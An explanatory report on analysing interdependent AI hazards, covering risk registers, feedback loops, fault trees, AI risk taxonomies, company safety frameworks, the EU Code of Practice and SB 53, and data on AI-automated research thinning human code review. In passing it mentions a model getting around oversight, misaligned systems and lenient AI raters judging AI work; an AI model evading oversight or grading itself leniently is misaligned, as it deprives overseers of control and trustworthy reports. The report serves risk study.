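# Feedback loops and interdependence among hazards in AI risk analysis

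## Hazards, risk registers and feedback loops

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to work out how a system could cause harm while there is still time to change it. Its main methods were developed for weapons, aircraft and nuclear plants, and researchers are now adapting them to artificial intelligence. Most of these methods produce either a list of hazards or a diagram that runs in one direction, from causes to harm, but some AI hazards form feedback loops. For example, a developer that rushes its releases may weaken its own checks, which may let more abuse through, and dealing with that abuse may leave the checkers with even less time.

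A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it more strictly as a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the surroundings. A server from which any employee can copy a model is a hazard in this sense. The loss is the theft of the model, which also requires a thief. For AI, *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023) also counts dangerous conditions that arise from activities related to an AI system, which would include an understaffed review team. The term can reasonably be extended to a race between companies. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, point out that a source of risk may have sources of its own, so it often makes sense to assess the sources as risks too. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that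 performs as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) Risk is a measure, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), following the safety standards, treats as some combination of the severity and likelihood of harm.

A risk register is a table of risks, usually with a likelihood, severity, owner and mitigation for each. In *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues recommend recording likelihood and impact so that managers can rank and discuss the risks. Registers for AI take much the same form. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, each entry is a short one-way chain that must start from an element of the system, pass through a failure mode such as outside manipulation,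 and end in a hazard.

A hypothetical AI developer lists six hazards in its risk register. Its models may become more capable faster than it planned (capability gain, G). It hands more and more of its research to those models (automated AI research, R). Rivals push it to release sooner (competitive pressure, P). Its checks on models may become less effective (weakened oversight, O), thieves may break into its systems (security breach, S), and customers may use its models to commit crimes (misuse, M). Two rows of the register might look like this.

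| ID | Hazard | Causes | Likelihood | Severity | Owner | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | Weakened oversight: reviewers approve releases without full checks | Release deadlines; urgent work that takes reviewers away | Medium | High | Head of model review | Minimum review period before each release |
| M | Misuse: customers use a model for fraud or cyberattacks | Harmful behaviour that testing missed; stolen accounts | Medium | High | Head of customer safety | Monitor use; ban accounts; form an incident team for serious cases |

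Each row is sensible on its own, but the two hazards may reinforce each other. Suppose the "urgent work" in row O is mostly misuse cases, which the incident team borrows model reviewers to handle because they know the models best. Suppose also that the reviewers would have caught the behaviour "that testing missed" in row M if they had had another week. Then weakened oversight increases misuse, which weakens oversight further. The register contains both halves of this loop, but in different words and under different owners, who have little reason to read each other's causes. No row describes the loop itself. The scores may also be inaccurate, since each owner probably wrote "medium" on the assumption that the other hazard would not change.

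The incident team is both a mitigation in row M and a cause in row O. *C2AIRA* has a category for this, "mitigation risks", which includes new risks that a safeguard introduces.

### Four relations that look alike

A link is a claim that one hazard makes another more or less likely or severe. It has a direction and a sign. Koessler and Schuett mention that many people in AI governance worry that competition may lead AGI companies to cut corners on safety. In the invented company, this is a positive link from P to O, meaning that more pressure brings weaker oversight. As stated, the link goes one way. It would become part of a feedback loop if cutting corners also increased the pressure, for example because rivals answered the company's faster releases with faster ones of their own, but that second link would need its own evidence.

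A common cause is a factor that makes several hazards more likely without any of them causing another. If the company freezes hiring, it soon has too few model reviewers and security engineers, so weakened oversight and a security breach both become more likely. An analyst who sees the two rise together might draw a causal arrow between them, and the company might then spend money on oversight in the mistaken hope of improving security.

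Statistical correlation is weaker than either. It means only that two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If months with many security alerts also have many misuse reports, the counts alone are not enough to tell whether stolen passwords led to misuse, the company gained customers, or it installed a logging tool that catches more of both.

A feedback loop is a chain of links that returns to the hazard it started from. Capability gain and automated research could form one. More capable models do more of the company's research, and faster research produces more capable models.

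One way to tell the four apart is to consider what would happen if the company lowered one hazard and changed nothing else. If the only connection is a one-way link from P to O, reducing the pressure improves oversight, but improving oversight doesn't change the pressure. If two hazards share only a common cause, lowering one doesn't affect the other. In a loop, the change feeds back to the hazard that was lowered. For example, slowing automated research slows capability gain, which slows automated research further. A bare correlation gives no basis for predicting what the company's action would do.

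The number of possible relations grows quickly with the number of hazards. Correlation has no direction, so *n* hazards have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible correlations, or 15 for six hazards. Links do have a direction, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links, or 30 for six hazards. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) count the pairs among the parameters of a risk model and find ten pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. They report that most current models assume the parameters are independent, and they think this assumption is rarely justified. Leaving out a connection is also a claim about the world, but few analysts record it as one.

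### Reinforcing loops, balancing loops and delay

A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, while a balancing loop counteracts it. A link is positive if its two ends move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. A loop is reinforcing if the product of its links' signs is positive and balancing if the product is negative. For example, weakened oversight raises misuse (positive) and misuse weakens oversight (positive), so this loop is reinforcing. If the company also restricts access to its strongest model whenever misuse rises, it creates a balancing loop, because more misuse brings more restriction (positive) and more restriction brings less misuse (negative).

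The same reinforcing loop can help the company as well as harm it. If the company hires three more reviewers, they catch more harmful behaviour before release, fewer incidents follow, and the reviewers keep more of their time for reviewing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures might spread through a civilisation, notes that reinforcing effects may stay bounded, that responses may dampen a disruption, and that the analyst has to establish the direction and strength of the effects for the particular system. Its example is a communications failure that hampers emergency coordination, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure.

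Delay is the time between a change in one hazard and its effect on the next. The invented company can move a reviewer to an incident team in an afternoon, but hiring and training a replacement might take six months. The reinforcing loop could therefore run for six months before any correction that depends on new staff takes effect. If incidents have died down by the time the new people arrive, management may cut the posts again just before the next wave. A diagram that shows the correct links but not the delays would miss this. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists the time delay between an AI's outputs and the larger system among the factors that matter most to risk, along with how well operators can correct a malfunction.

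A diagram is cyclic if following its arrows can lead back to the starting point, and acyclic otherwise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes its feedback as a cycle, E₁ → E₂ → E₃ → E₁, but cautions that the last arrow does not mean a return to an earlier event. The symbols stand for processes that affect one another over time. For example, oversight in March affects misuse in April, which affects oversight in May. When the variables are dated this way, every arrow points forward in time and the diagram is acyclic, even though the mechanism repeats. This matters because some standard tools require acyclic diagrams, including Bayesian networks, in which each variable has a probability that depends on its direct causes. Jackson and colleagues note that these networks cannot represent a feedback loop directly without extensions.

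### Whether a loop is worth representing

A list has advantages over a web of arrows. A manager can read a register in ten minutes, give each row to one person and check next quarter whether that person did the work. An auditor can make the same check two years later. Trees share some of these advantages, since a reader can follow a branch to its end. Koessler and Schuett, who selected ten techniques from other industries for use at AGI companies, give simplicity as a reason for including two of them. They also doubt that fault trees and event trees (both described below) are enough on their own for catastrophic AI risk, where technical, economic and political factors interact. But in a diagram with thirty possible arrows, it is unclear who is responsible for each arrow, and two competent analysts may well draw different webs from the same facts.

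A loop needs more than a note in the risk register if accounting for it would change a decision. In the invented company, borrowing reviewers to handle incidents seems to have little downside when row M is read alone. The downside looks larger when row O is read too, and the company might then pay for separate incident staff or set a minimum number of reviewers whom nobody may reassign. If incident work took only two reviewers out of a hundred for one day a year, the loop would still exist but wouldn't change the company's choices, so a note would be enough. The Praxis Framework's *Risk Register*, a template for project managers, already allows for something similar with cross-references from a new risk entry to the original one, though such notes help only if someone follows them in both directions.

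### Where trees came from, and the systems view

By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers could use fault-tree analysis to estimate the probability of a complicated chain of equipment failures, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission's predecessor wanted to show the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Rasmussen planned to calculate probabilities for countless chains of component failures and add them up, Wellock writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

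The result was NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale application of fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst coolant pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. Rasmussen's team used event trees to define thousands of accident paths. A fault tree works backward from one unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. With data on pumps, valves and human error, the team could estimate how often a whole safety system would fail, even without data on such failures. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980. It also considered shared causes, and NRC published an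 appendix on "common mode failures". The team conceded that it could not prove it had covered every accident sequence.

Critics attacked the study's numbers. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible", and the commission disavowed the executive summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. The study had named small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in it. This is good evidence that trees can direct attention to the right weakness even when the probabilities attached to them are unreliable.

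Three Mile Island also led the sociologist Charles Perrow to argue that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine unplanned and unexpected interactions between parts with coupling so tight that a change in one part quickly affects the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic, because the only remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, and designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. They do share his distrust of added safety devices. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. They also correct Perrow by pointing out that an accident can happen without any part failing.

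In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson cites the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander as accidents in which each component behaved as its designers had planned, but they had not planned or had misunderstood the effects on the whole system. She argues more broadly that models built from chains of events favour linear causes and make feedback hard to include. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, managers cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff over a long period until almost any error could have set off the 1984 disaster. In her account, this was a gradual decline under cost pressure rather than a feedback loop, but an analysis that begins with the final error still misses it. Leveson later developed a rival method, STPA, which studies how controllers and the information they receive can leave a system unsafe, so she has a stake in the argument.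 Cases picked after the fact can also show what a chain of events leaves out without showing that another method would have caught it beforehand.

The complaint still has some force for AI, because attackers and defenders both respond to what models can do. Jackson and colleagues argue that methods developed for fairly static systems suit AI poorly, partly because a new capability changes the attacks, the attacks change the countermeasures, and an analyst's initial estimate no longer describes the situation.

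## What current AI risk lists say about links between risks

A risk list can record a link between risks in a field (such as a column headed "affected by"), in a diagram with arrows, or in a rule that requires someone to reassess one risk when another changes. Rules are the easiest to miss because they tend to be in the procedures, away from the list.

A quick way to find missing links between risks is to pick two that plausibly affect each other and imagine a change in one. In the invented company, suppose the owner of weakened oversight (O) raises its likelihood from medium to high. If nothing in the document would lead the owner of misuse (M) to review that risk, the document doesn't link the two in practice, even if its introduction mentions that risks interact.

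Many documents also mention links between risks in their prose, and searching for "cascade", "compound", "amplify", "interact" and "overall" will find many of them. For each hit, the reviewer should note which risk affects which, and whether the document gives any evidence. The reviewer can't record a link from a sentence like "AI risks are interconnected", because it doesn't specify which risk affects which.

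### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that other authors have described. Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, reports 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. A few months earlier, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reported over 1,600 from 65 frameworks. These totals count descriptions, and because the team extracts entries from each framework separately, the same hazard can appear many times under different names. A company that copied forty entries on fraud into its risk register might have only two or three distinct hazards.

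According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database records each risk's source, quotes, page numbers, and codes from two taxonomies. None of these fields links one risk to another.

The Causal Taxonomy sorts risks by who or what caused them (a human, an AI system or something else), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Despite its name, it doesn't record whether one risk contributed to another. Misuse at the invented company would get the codes "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment" whether or not a shortage of reviewers had allowed it.

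The Domain Taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Some subdomain descriptions include links between risks. Here is roughly where the six hazards from the example would go.

| Hazard | Closest subdomain | Link in its description |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (G) | 7.2, dangerous capabilities | Capabilities may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or system failure |
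| Automated AI research (R) | 7.2 again, which lists AI development as a capability | As above |
| Competitive pressure (P) | 6.4, competitive dynamics | Racing makes the release of unsafe systems more likely |
| Weakened oversight (O) | 6.5, governance failure, which mainly concerns regulation | Weak oversight leaves AI risks unmanaged |
| Security breach (S) | 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks | Attackers can cause data breaches and unsafe outputs |
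| Misuse (M) | 4.2, fraud; 4.3, cyberattacks and weapons | None to the other five hazards |

Every link in the table leads towards harm, with none in the opposite direction. Capability gain and automated research share a subdomain, so the loop between them doesn't appear as a link. No subdomain closely matches oversight within a company. The closest thing to a loop is subdomain 7.6, which covers interactions among several AI systems and mentions cascading failures and selection pressures.

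It would be unreasonable to expect a full set of links from a database this size. Its 1,725 entries have almost three million possible links between them, counting each direction separately, but its 24 subdomains have only 552, which a small team could go through in a few days.

### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. The frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards when a model reaches them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which draws on the 2025 versions, cites all three companies as testing models against such thresholds. Companies revise these documents, so the versions now in force may differ. Chin (2025) writes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic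 AI Risks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats three areas as settled: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

Each threshold works much like a row in a register, with a test attached. If a model crosses a cyber threshold but stays below a biological one, the company strengthens its cyber safeguards. This is a sensible way to decide which safeguards a model needs, but it is less useful for finding out whether they will last. If half the invented company's reviewers left, its model would score the same on every capability test, so no threshold would trigger even though the checks behind the thresholds had become weaker. *Open Problems* makes a related criticism, that many company frameworks cover how a model is deployed less systematically than what it can do.

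Thresholds for AI research come closest to describing a feedback loop, because a model that does AI research well can help build its successor. A test can show whether a model has reached such a threshold, but estimating how much sooner its successor will reach the cyber and biological thresholds requires separate analysis.

The way companies judge acceptable risk may also create a feedback loop. Many assess marginal risk, meaning the extra risk compared with some baseline, and some use a competitor's model as the baseline. If one company releases a model because it is only 10% riskier than its rival's, and the rival then does the same, five such releases raise the risk by about 61%, although each increase looks small. *Open Problems* describes this as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but a reviewer can easily check which baseline a company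 uses.

### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

Developers can voluntarily use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text and includes a statement from the drafting chairs, who expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

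For each systemic risk, Measure 3.3, on systemic risk modelling, requires the developer to use modelling methods that are at least state of the art, build on the scenarios it has already written, and take into account the information it gathered while identifying and analysing the risk. The measure doesn't mention other risks. Chin lists four systemic risks that the Code specifies: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A developer could apparently meet the wording of Measure 3.3 with a separate model for each. State-of-the-art methods should arguably include interactions between risks, but experts haven't agreed on a method for this, so it's hard to hold a company to one.

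Other parts of the Code leave more room for links between risks. Chin reports that its list of risk characteristics includes "compounding or cascading". Under Measure 4.1, developers define measurable tiers for each risk, then justify why each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. The measure gives no method for getting from the individual risks to the overall one, which matters because the same individual scores can produce different overall risks. Suppose each of the four specified risks has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3.9%, and the chance of all four is one in a hundred million. If all four depend on the same security breach and always occur together, the chance of at least one falls to 1%, but the chance of all four rises to 1%.

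Several of the Code's rules would also help a reviewer who was looking for links:

- Measure 7.1 has the developer report how it uses a model, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. This is where automated research (R) and oversight (O) could show up together.
- Under Measure 7.2, the developer describes the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The invented company could write that its approval assumes a minimum number of reviewers.
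- When a risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 has the developer add safeguards and then start again from risk identification. A second round like this might reveal that the new incident team is borrowing reviewers.
- Commitment 6 treats theft of a model as a source of other systemic risks, and ties the required security to the model's current and expected capabilities.

The Code has places where a developer can record a link between risks, and it has a rule for reassessment, but in most cases the developer has to notice the link first.

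California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. This definition suits sudden disasters better than feedback loops. If weakened oversight and misuse worsened each other through thousands of modest frauds, the total damage might pass a billion dollars without any one incident coming close. The law does require developers to address the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so one requirement covers both R and O.

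### Two general registers

Compilers of general risk registers have had longer to deal with connections between risks. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey about 33 global risks, conducted in August and September 2025, of more than 1,300 experts from academia, business, government and civil society. The report's main result is a ranking, with geoeconomic confrontation at the top, but it also includes a diagram of links between the risks, published in the World Economic Forum's *Infographics* (2026) as an "interconnections map".

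In recent editions, the Forum has made this map by asking people which other risks a given risk is likely to trigger and counting the answers. A thick line means that many respondents chose the same pair. That is decent evidence that informed people expect the link, and a good reason to shortlist it, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is, how long it takes or by what mechanism it might occur. Respondents who read the same newspapers may also name the same pairs, and a link that few people have thought about will look weak even if it is strong.

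Loops on such a map need even more careful interpretation. Suppose 40% of respondents think that risk A triggers risk B, and 40% think that B triggers A. The map would show arrows in both directions, but the two groups may not overlap, in which case no respondent believes in the loop. If both figures were 60%, at least 20% of respondents would believe both halves, assuming everyone answered both questions. Even those people might have had different circumstances in mind for each half.

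The choice of items also limits what the map can show. The World Economic Forum lists the adverse outcomes of AI as a single item, so most of the six hazards in the example, and any loops between them, would be hidden inside one dot. In the latest edition, the Forum also renamed "Cyber espionage and warfare" as "Cyber insecurity". If the new map has a line that earlier maps lack, it could reflect a change in expert opinion or only the broader name.

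The UK government's National Risk Register works from scenarios instead. For each risk, it describes a reasonable worst case and scores the likelihood and impact. The scenario descriptions include links between risks. For example, a failure of the national electricity network also disrupts telecommunications and water supplies. Unlike a line on a survey map, this gives readers a mechanism to check, but the chain runs only one way, and they have to go through the entries to find it.

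### Why the links are missing

*Open Problems* lists the modelling of interdependencies between risks as an unsolved problem in AI risk analysis. It classifies the problem as a "lack of consensus" rather than poor implementation, meaning that there is no agreed method for companies to apply. The review recommends that developers, risk-modelling researchers and specialists in fields such as biosecurity work on it together.

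Some tools for finding hazards have the same weakness. The review cites Koessler and Schuett, who consider fishbone diagrams a poor fit for risks with non-linear interactions, such as competition between companies. These diagrams work backwards from an event to its possible causes.

The newer models in the review mostly trace a path from a capability to a harm. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) estimate how far AI lowers the cost of the hardest steps in a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues (2025) break a scenario into a sequence of events, estimate each step with and without AI, and combine the results. Researchers have applied this approach to nine cyber risks. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) come closer to modelling interaction, using "propagation operators" to represent how a risk grows as it accumulates or spreads through society. All of these models need data from several sources, including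 capability tests, usage records and incident reports, and the review finds that researchers still need better ways to combine these data. It also casts doubt on whether a single score can express a risk that consists of many interacting scenarios.

### Separate entries or linked ones

The lack of an agreed method is one reason to keep risks separate, but there are better ones, such as clear ownership, which the EU Code also calls for. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises the Code's eighth commitment as defining clear responsibilities and giving the people who hold them enough resources.

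Separate entries are also easier to test. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and engineers can check a design against that number. AI thresholds are cruder because they measure ability instead of expected harm, but an outsider can still check whether a model passed. If a threshold also depended on competitive pressure, it would change whenever a rival announced a product, and a company in a hurry would find it easier to argue that its model had passed.

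For some risks, a separate entry may be all an analyst needs. Chin classifies six catastrophic AI risks along seven dimensions, one of which is whether the path to harm is linear. He classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as linear: a model has a dangerous capability, a malicious person uses it to make and release a weapon, and people die. He recommends traditional techniques for linear risks and suggests methods like STPA for non-linear ones. This is a useful first sort, but the starting point of a linear path can still depend on other entries. The chance that a malicious person gets hold of the model, for example, depends on security and oversight, which are listed separately.

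In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment (systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend) and systemic risks. They argue that these categories overlap and amplify each other, so isolated safety measures are often insufficient. They also describe "risk amplifiers", such as race dynamics and corporate indifference, that make every category worse. These amplifiers are a good reason to record common causes, but they are weaker evidence of feedback loops. Some of the paper's examples do link one category to another, such as misuse that corrupts a model's training, but these links run in only one direction. Grey and Segerie expect most real-world risks to involve combinations of factors, but they don't give a count.

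Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to assessing systemic risk one model at a time. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas research on financial crises has studied for decades how institutions affect one another. If many banks used models trained on similar data, they might all react to bad news in the same way and make a market fall worse. No test of a single model would reveal this. They acknowledge that financial markets operate within better-defined rules than AI does, which limits the comparison. Assessing how models interact is also difficult in practice, because a developer can test its own model but has little access to anyone else's.

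Their objection is strongest for harms that involve many companies, where a regulator may be the only one who can see the whole pattern. The choice is less stark within a single company. The hypothetical company can keep its row for misuse, with the same owner and threshold, and still require the owner to reassess it whenever the number of reviewers falls.

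## Establishing which AI hazards affect each other

Requiring a risk's owner to reassess it when another risk changes only helps if the company has linked the right risks. The invented company has six hazards and thirty possible links between them. Someone could argue plausibly for almost any of these links, but a diagram showing all thirty would be useless, so the company needs a standard for deciding which to include.

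### What to write down before admitting a link

An analyst should be able to complete six entries before drawing an arrow from one hazard to another. The entries below are for the link from automated AI research (R) to weakened oversight (O).

| Entry | What it should contain | Example: R→O |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Who does what between the first hazard and the second | AI agents produce more changes than reviewers can read, so managers let some through on an automated check |
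| Direction | Which hazard changes the other | From R to O: more agents mean more to review, however good oversight is |
| Sign | Whether the second hazard rises or falls when the first rises | Positive: more automated research, weaker oversight |
| Delay | How long the effect takes | Weeks to months, as the backlog grows |
| Evidence | Observations of the mechanism at work | The share of changes that a person reads, before and after automation |
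| Refutation | An observation that would remove the link | People keep reading the same share of changes, just as carefully, while automated work grows |

"More capable models make everything riskier" doesn't count as a mechanism, because it doesn't describe anyone doing something that an analyst could check. Most links turn out to be weaker than they looked when it comes to the evidence entry, which has to show that the first hazard rose, that the second rose, and that the first contributed to the second. A news report often establishes only one of these and leaves the reader to assume the others.

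The analyst should write down what would refute a link before looking at the evidence. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away a contrary result, for example by deciding that oversight must have weakened in some way the figures didn't capture. If nobody can think of an observation that would count against a link, the company can keep the link only as an assumption.

### Causing, mitigating and requiring

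The mechanism also shows what kind of dependence the link describes. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, sets out a framework for modelling the risks of autonomous robots and begins with three kinds of dependency, using a robot's hand as the example:

- One risk factor causes another. Oil on the robot's fingers makes its grip slippery.
- Mitigating one risk factor causes another. The robot squeezes harder so that the object won't slip, and the pressure may damage it.
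- One risk factor requires another. The object breaks only if the robot squeezed too hard or the object fell onto a hard surface.

When the incident team borrowed reviewers to mitigate one hazard, it caused another. The company might make the same mistake if it protected its models from theft by letting fewer employees inspect them and, in doing so, locked out some of its reviewers.

Analysts can also check whether a link that looks like a cause is really a requirement. The company can't hand research to models that are incapable of doing it, so R requires some level of capability (G), and holding capability below that level would prevent R altogether. Misuse (M) doesn't require a security breach (S), because criminals can open an account instead of stealing a model, so perfect security would remove only some of the misuse.

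In Gleirscher's formal version, a risk factor is inactive, active or mitigated. "A causes B" means that whenever A is active, B becomes active within a set time and stays active until A ends. "A requires B" means that A can become active only if B was already active. No factor may appear on both sides of the same dependency, so a factor can't cause or require itself, which Gleirscher calls the "chicken and egg" problem.

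An analyst could still write "A causes B" and "B causes A" as two separate dependencies, but this would model a feedback loop poorly. Because the factors are either on or off, the pair would mean only that both are on together, and the model could not show each making the other worse. Two mutual requirements would be stranger still, because if G required R and R required G, neither could ever start.

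### Drawing the links

Causal loop diagrams, which come from system dynamics modelling, are better suited to matters of degree. Each item is a quantity that can rise or fall, and each arrow carries a plus or a minus. A plus means that a rise in the first quantity makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus means that it makes the second lower. Two short strokes across an arrow mark a delay. Analysts usually write R in the middle of a reinforcing loop and B in the middle of a balancing one, but R already stands for automated research here, so it is clearer to write the words out.

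The phrase "than it would otherwise have been" matters because if the company cut its automated research by half, its models would still improve, but more slowly. A reader who took the plus sign to mean that capability falls whenever research falls would mistakenly reject the link.

Variable names can also cause errors. O stands for *weakened* oversight, so a rise in O means worse oversight. If someone renamed it "oversight" without changing the signs, the sign on every arrow into or out of it would be wrong.

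The six-hazard example has ten links. Two form the loop between capability gain and automated research (G→R and R→G). A capability gain also prompts rivals to respond, which puts the company under more pressure (G→P), and that pressure leads it to train its next model sooner (P→G). Both automated research and competitive pressure weaken oversight, the first by producing more work than reviewers can read (R→O) and the second by shortening the time they have (P→O). Weaker oversight lets flaws into the company's systems that thieves can use (O→S). Once thieves have a model, they can remove its safeguards and use it for crime (S→M). Greater capability also makes misuse more damaging, even without theft (G→M).

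These nine links are all positive. The tenth, from misuse to competitive pressure (M→P), is negative because visible misuse can lead companies to pause and governments to make rules, both of which give everyone more time. This link turns some chains of harm into balancing loops. For example, pressure weakens oversight, weaker oversight leads to a breach, the breach leads to misuse, and misuse reduces the pressure. This loop is balancing because it has three positive links and one negative link, so the product of their signs is negative.

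The example leaves out the other twenty links. It omits the loop between oversight and misuse from the company's risk register because the company has since hired separate incident staff. It omits the direct effect of weak oversight on misuse only to keep the example small, and a real analysis would probably include it. It would also be reasonable to add a link from O back to R, since skipping human review speeds up the research if review slows it down.

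### Capability gain and automated research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed, self-reported figures on G→R. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its method fails to attribute some of Claude's code to Claude.

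Writing code is only one part of research, so Anthropic later built an index that covers more of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The company based this figure on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A lenient AI rater could inflate the 26%, but leniency could explain the whole rise only if the rater became far more lenient within six months.

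The figures show R rising, but not whether capability drove the rise. A company could also automate more because it bought more computing power or told its staff to use the tools. Anthropic has some evidence consistent with people delegating more because the models fail less. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and staff have had to correct it less often. However, another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded.

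Outside checks on figures like these are rare but useful. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the research-automation part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. It also objected more broadly that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. For the same reason, an analyst shouldn't wait for full automation before drawing G→R.

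Output figures overstate the return link, R→G. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, but Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat smaller. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

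These numbers can all be right. Suppose models do 60% of the work four times as fast and people do the other 40% at the old speed. The project then takes 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic cites it to explain why human code review has become a bottleneck.

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. The delay on G→R may therefore be very short, and an outsider who counted from the release date would miss the start of the effect. The experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration is. Its likelihood depends on whether the loop exists and is strong enough to sustain itself.

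### Automated research and oversight

The best evidence on R→O comes from outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone normally reviews before merging. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

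To estimate the effect of AI on output, they compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI tools with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

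Review changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Whether this amounts to weaker oversight depends on the measure. With three times as many pull requests, reviewers commented on more of them in total than before. But if the 89% also held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The second count is more relevant to a hazard analysis because a flaw can enter through any change that nobody read.

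He and colleagues also looked for harm and didn't find it. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a change after it has caused trouble, declined slightly across the company and didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results count against the claim that less human review soon leads to worse software. They are weaker evidence about slow or hidden damage, because someone has to notice a problem before reverting a change, and the researchers say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

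The study has two further limits as evidence for R→O. Its careful comparison covers only output, while the review figures are a single company-wide trend whose cause the researchers do not estimate. The company also had a public target for merged pull requests, which could have made reviewers hurry even without AI. In terms of the six-hazard example, pressure (P) may be a common cause of more automation and thinner review.

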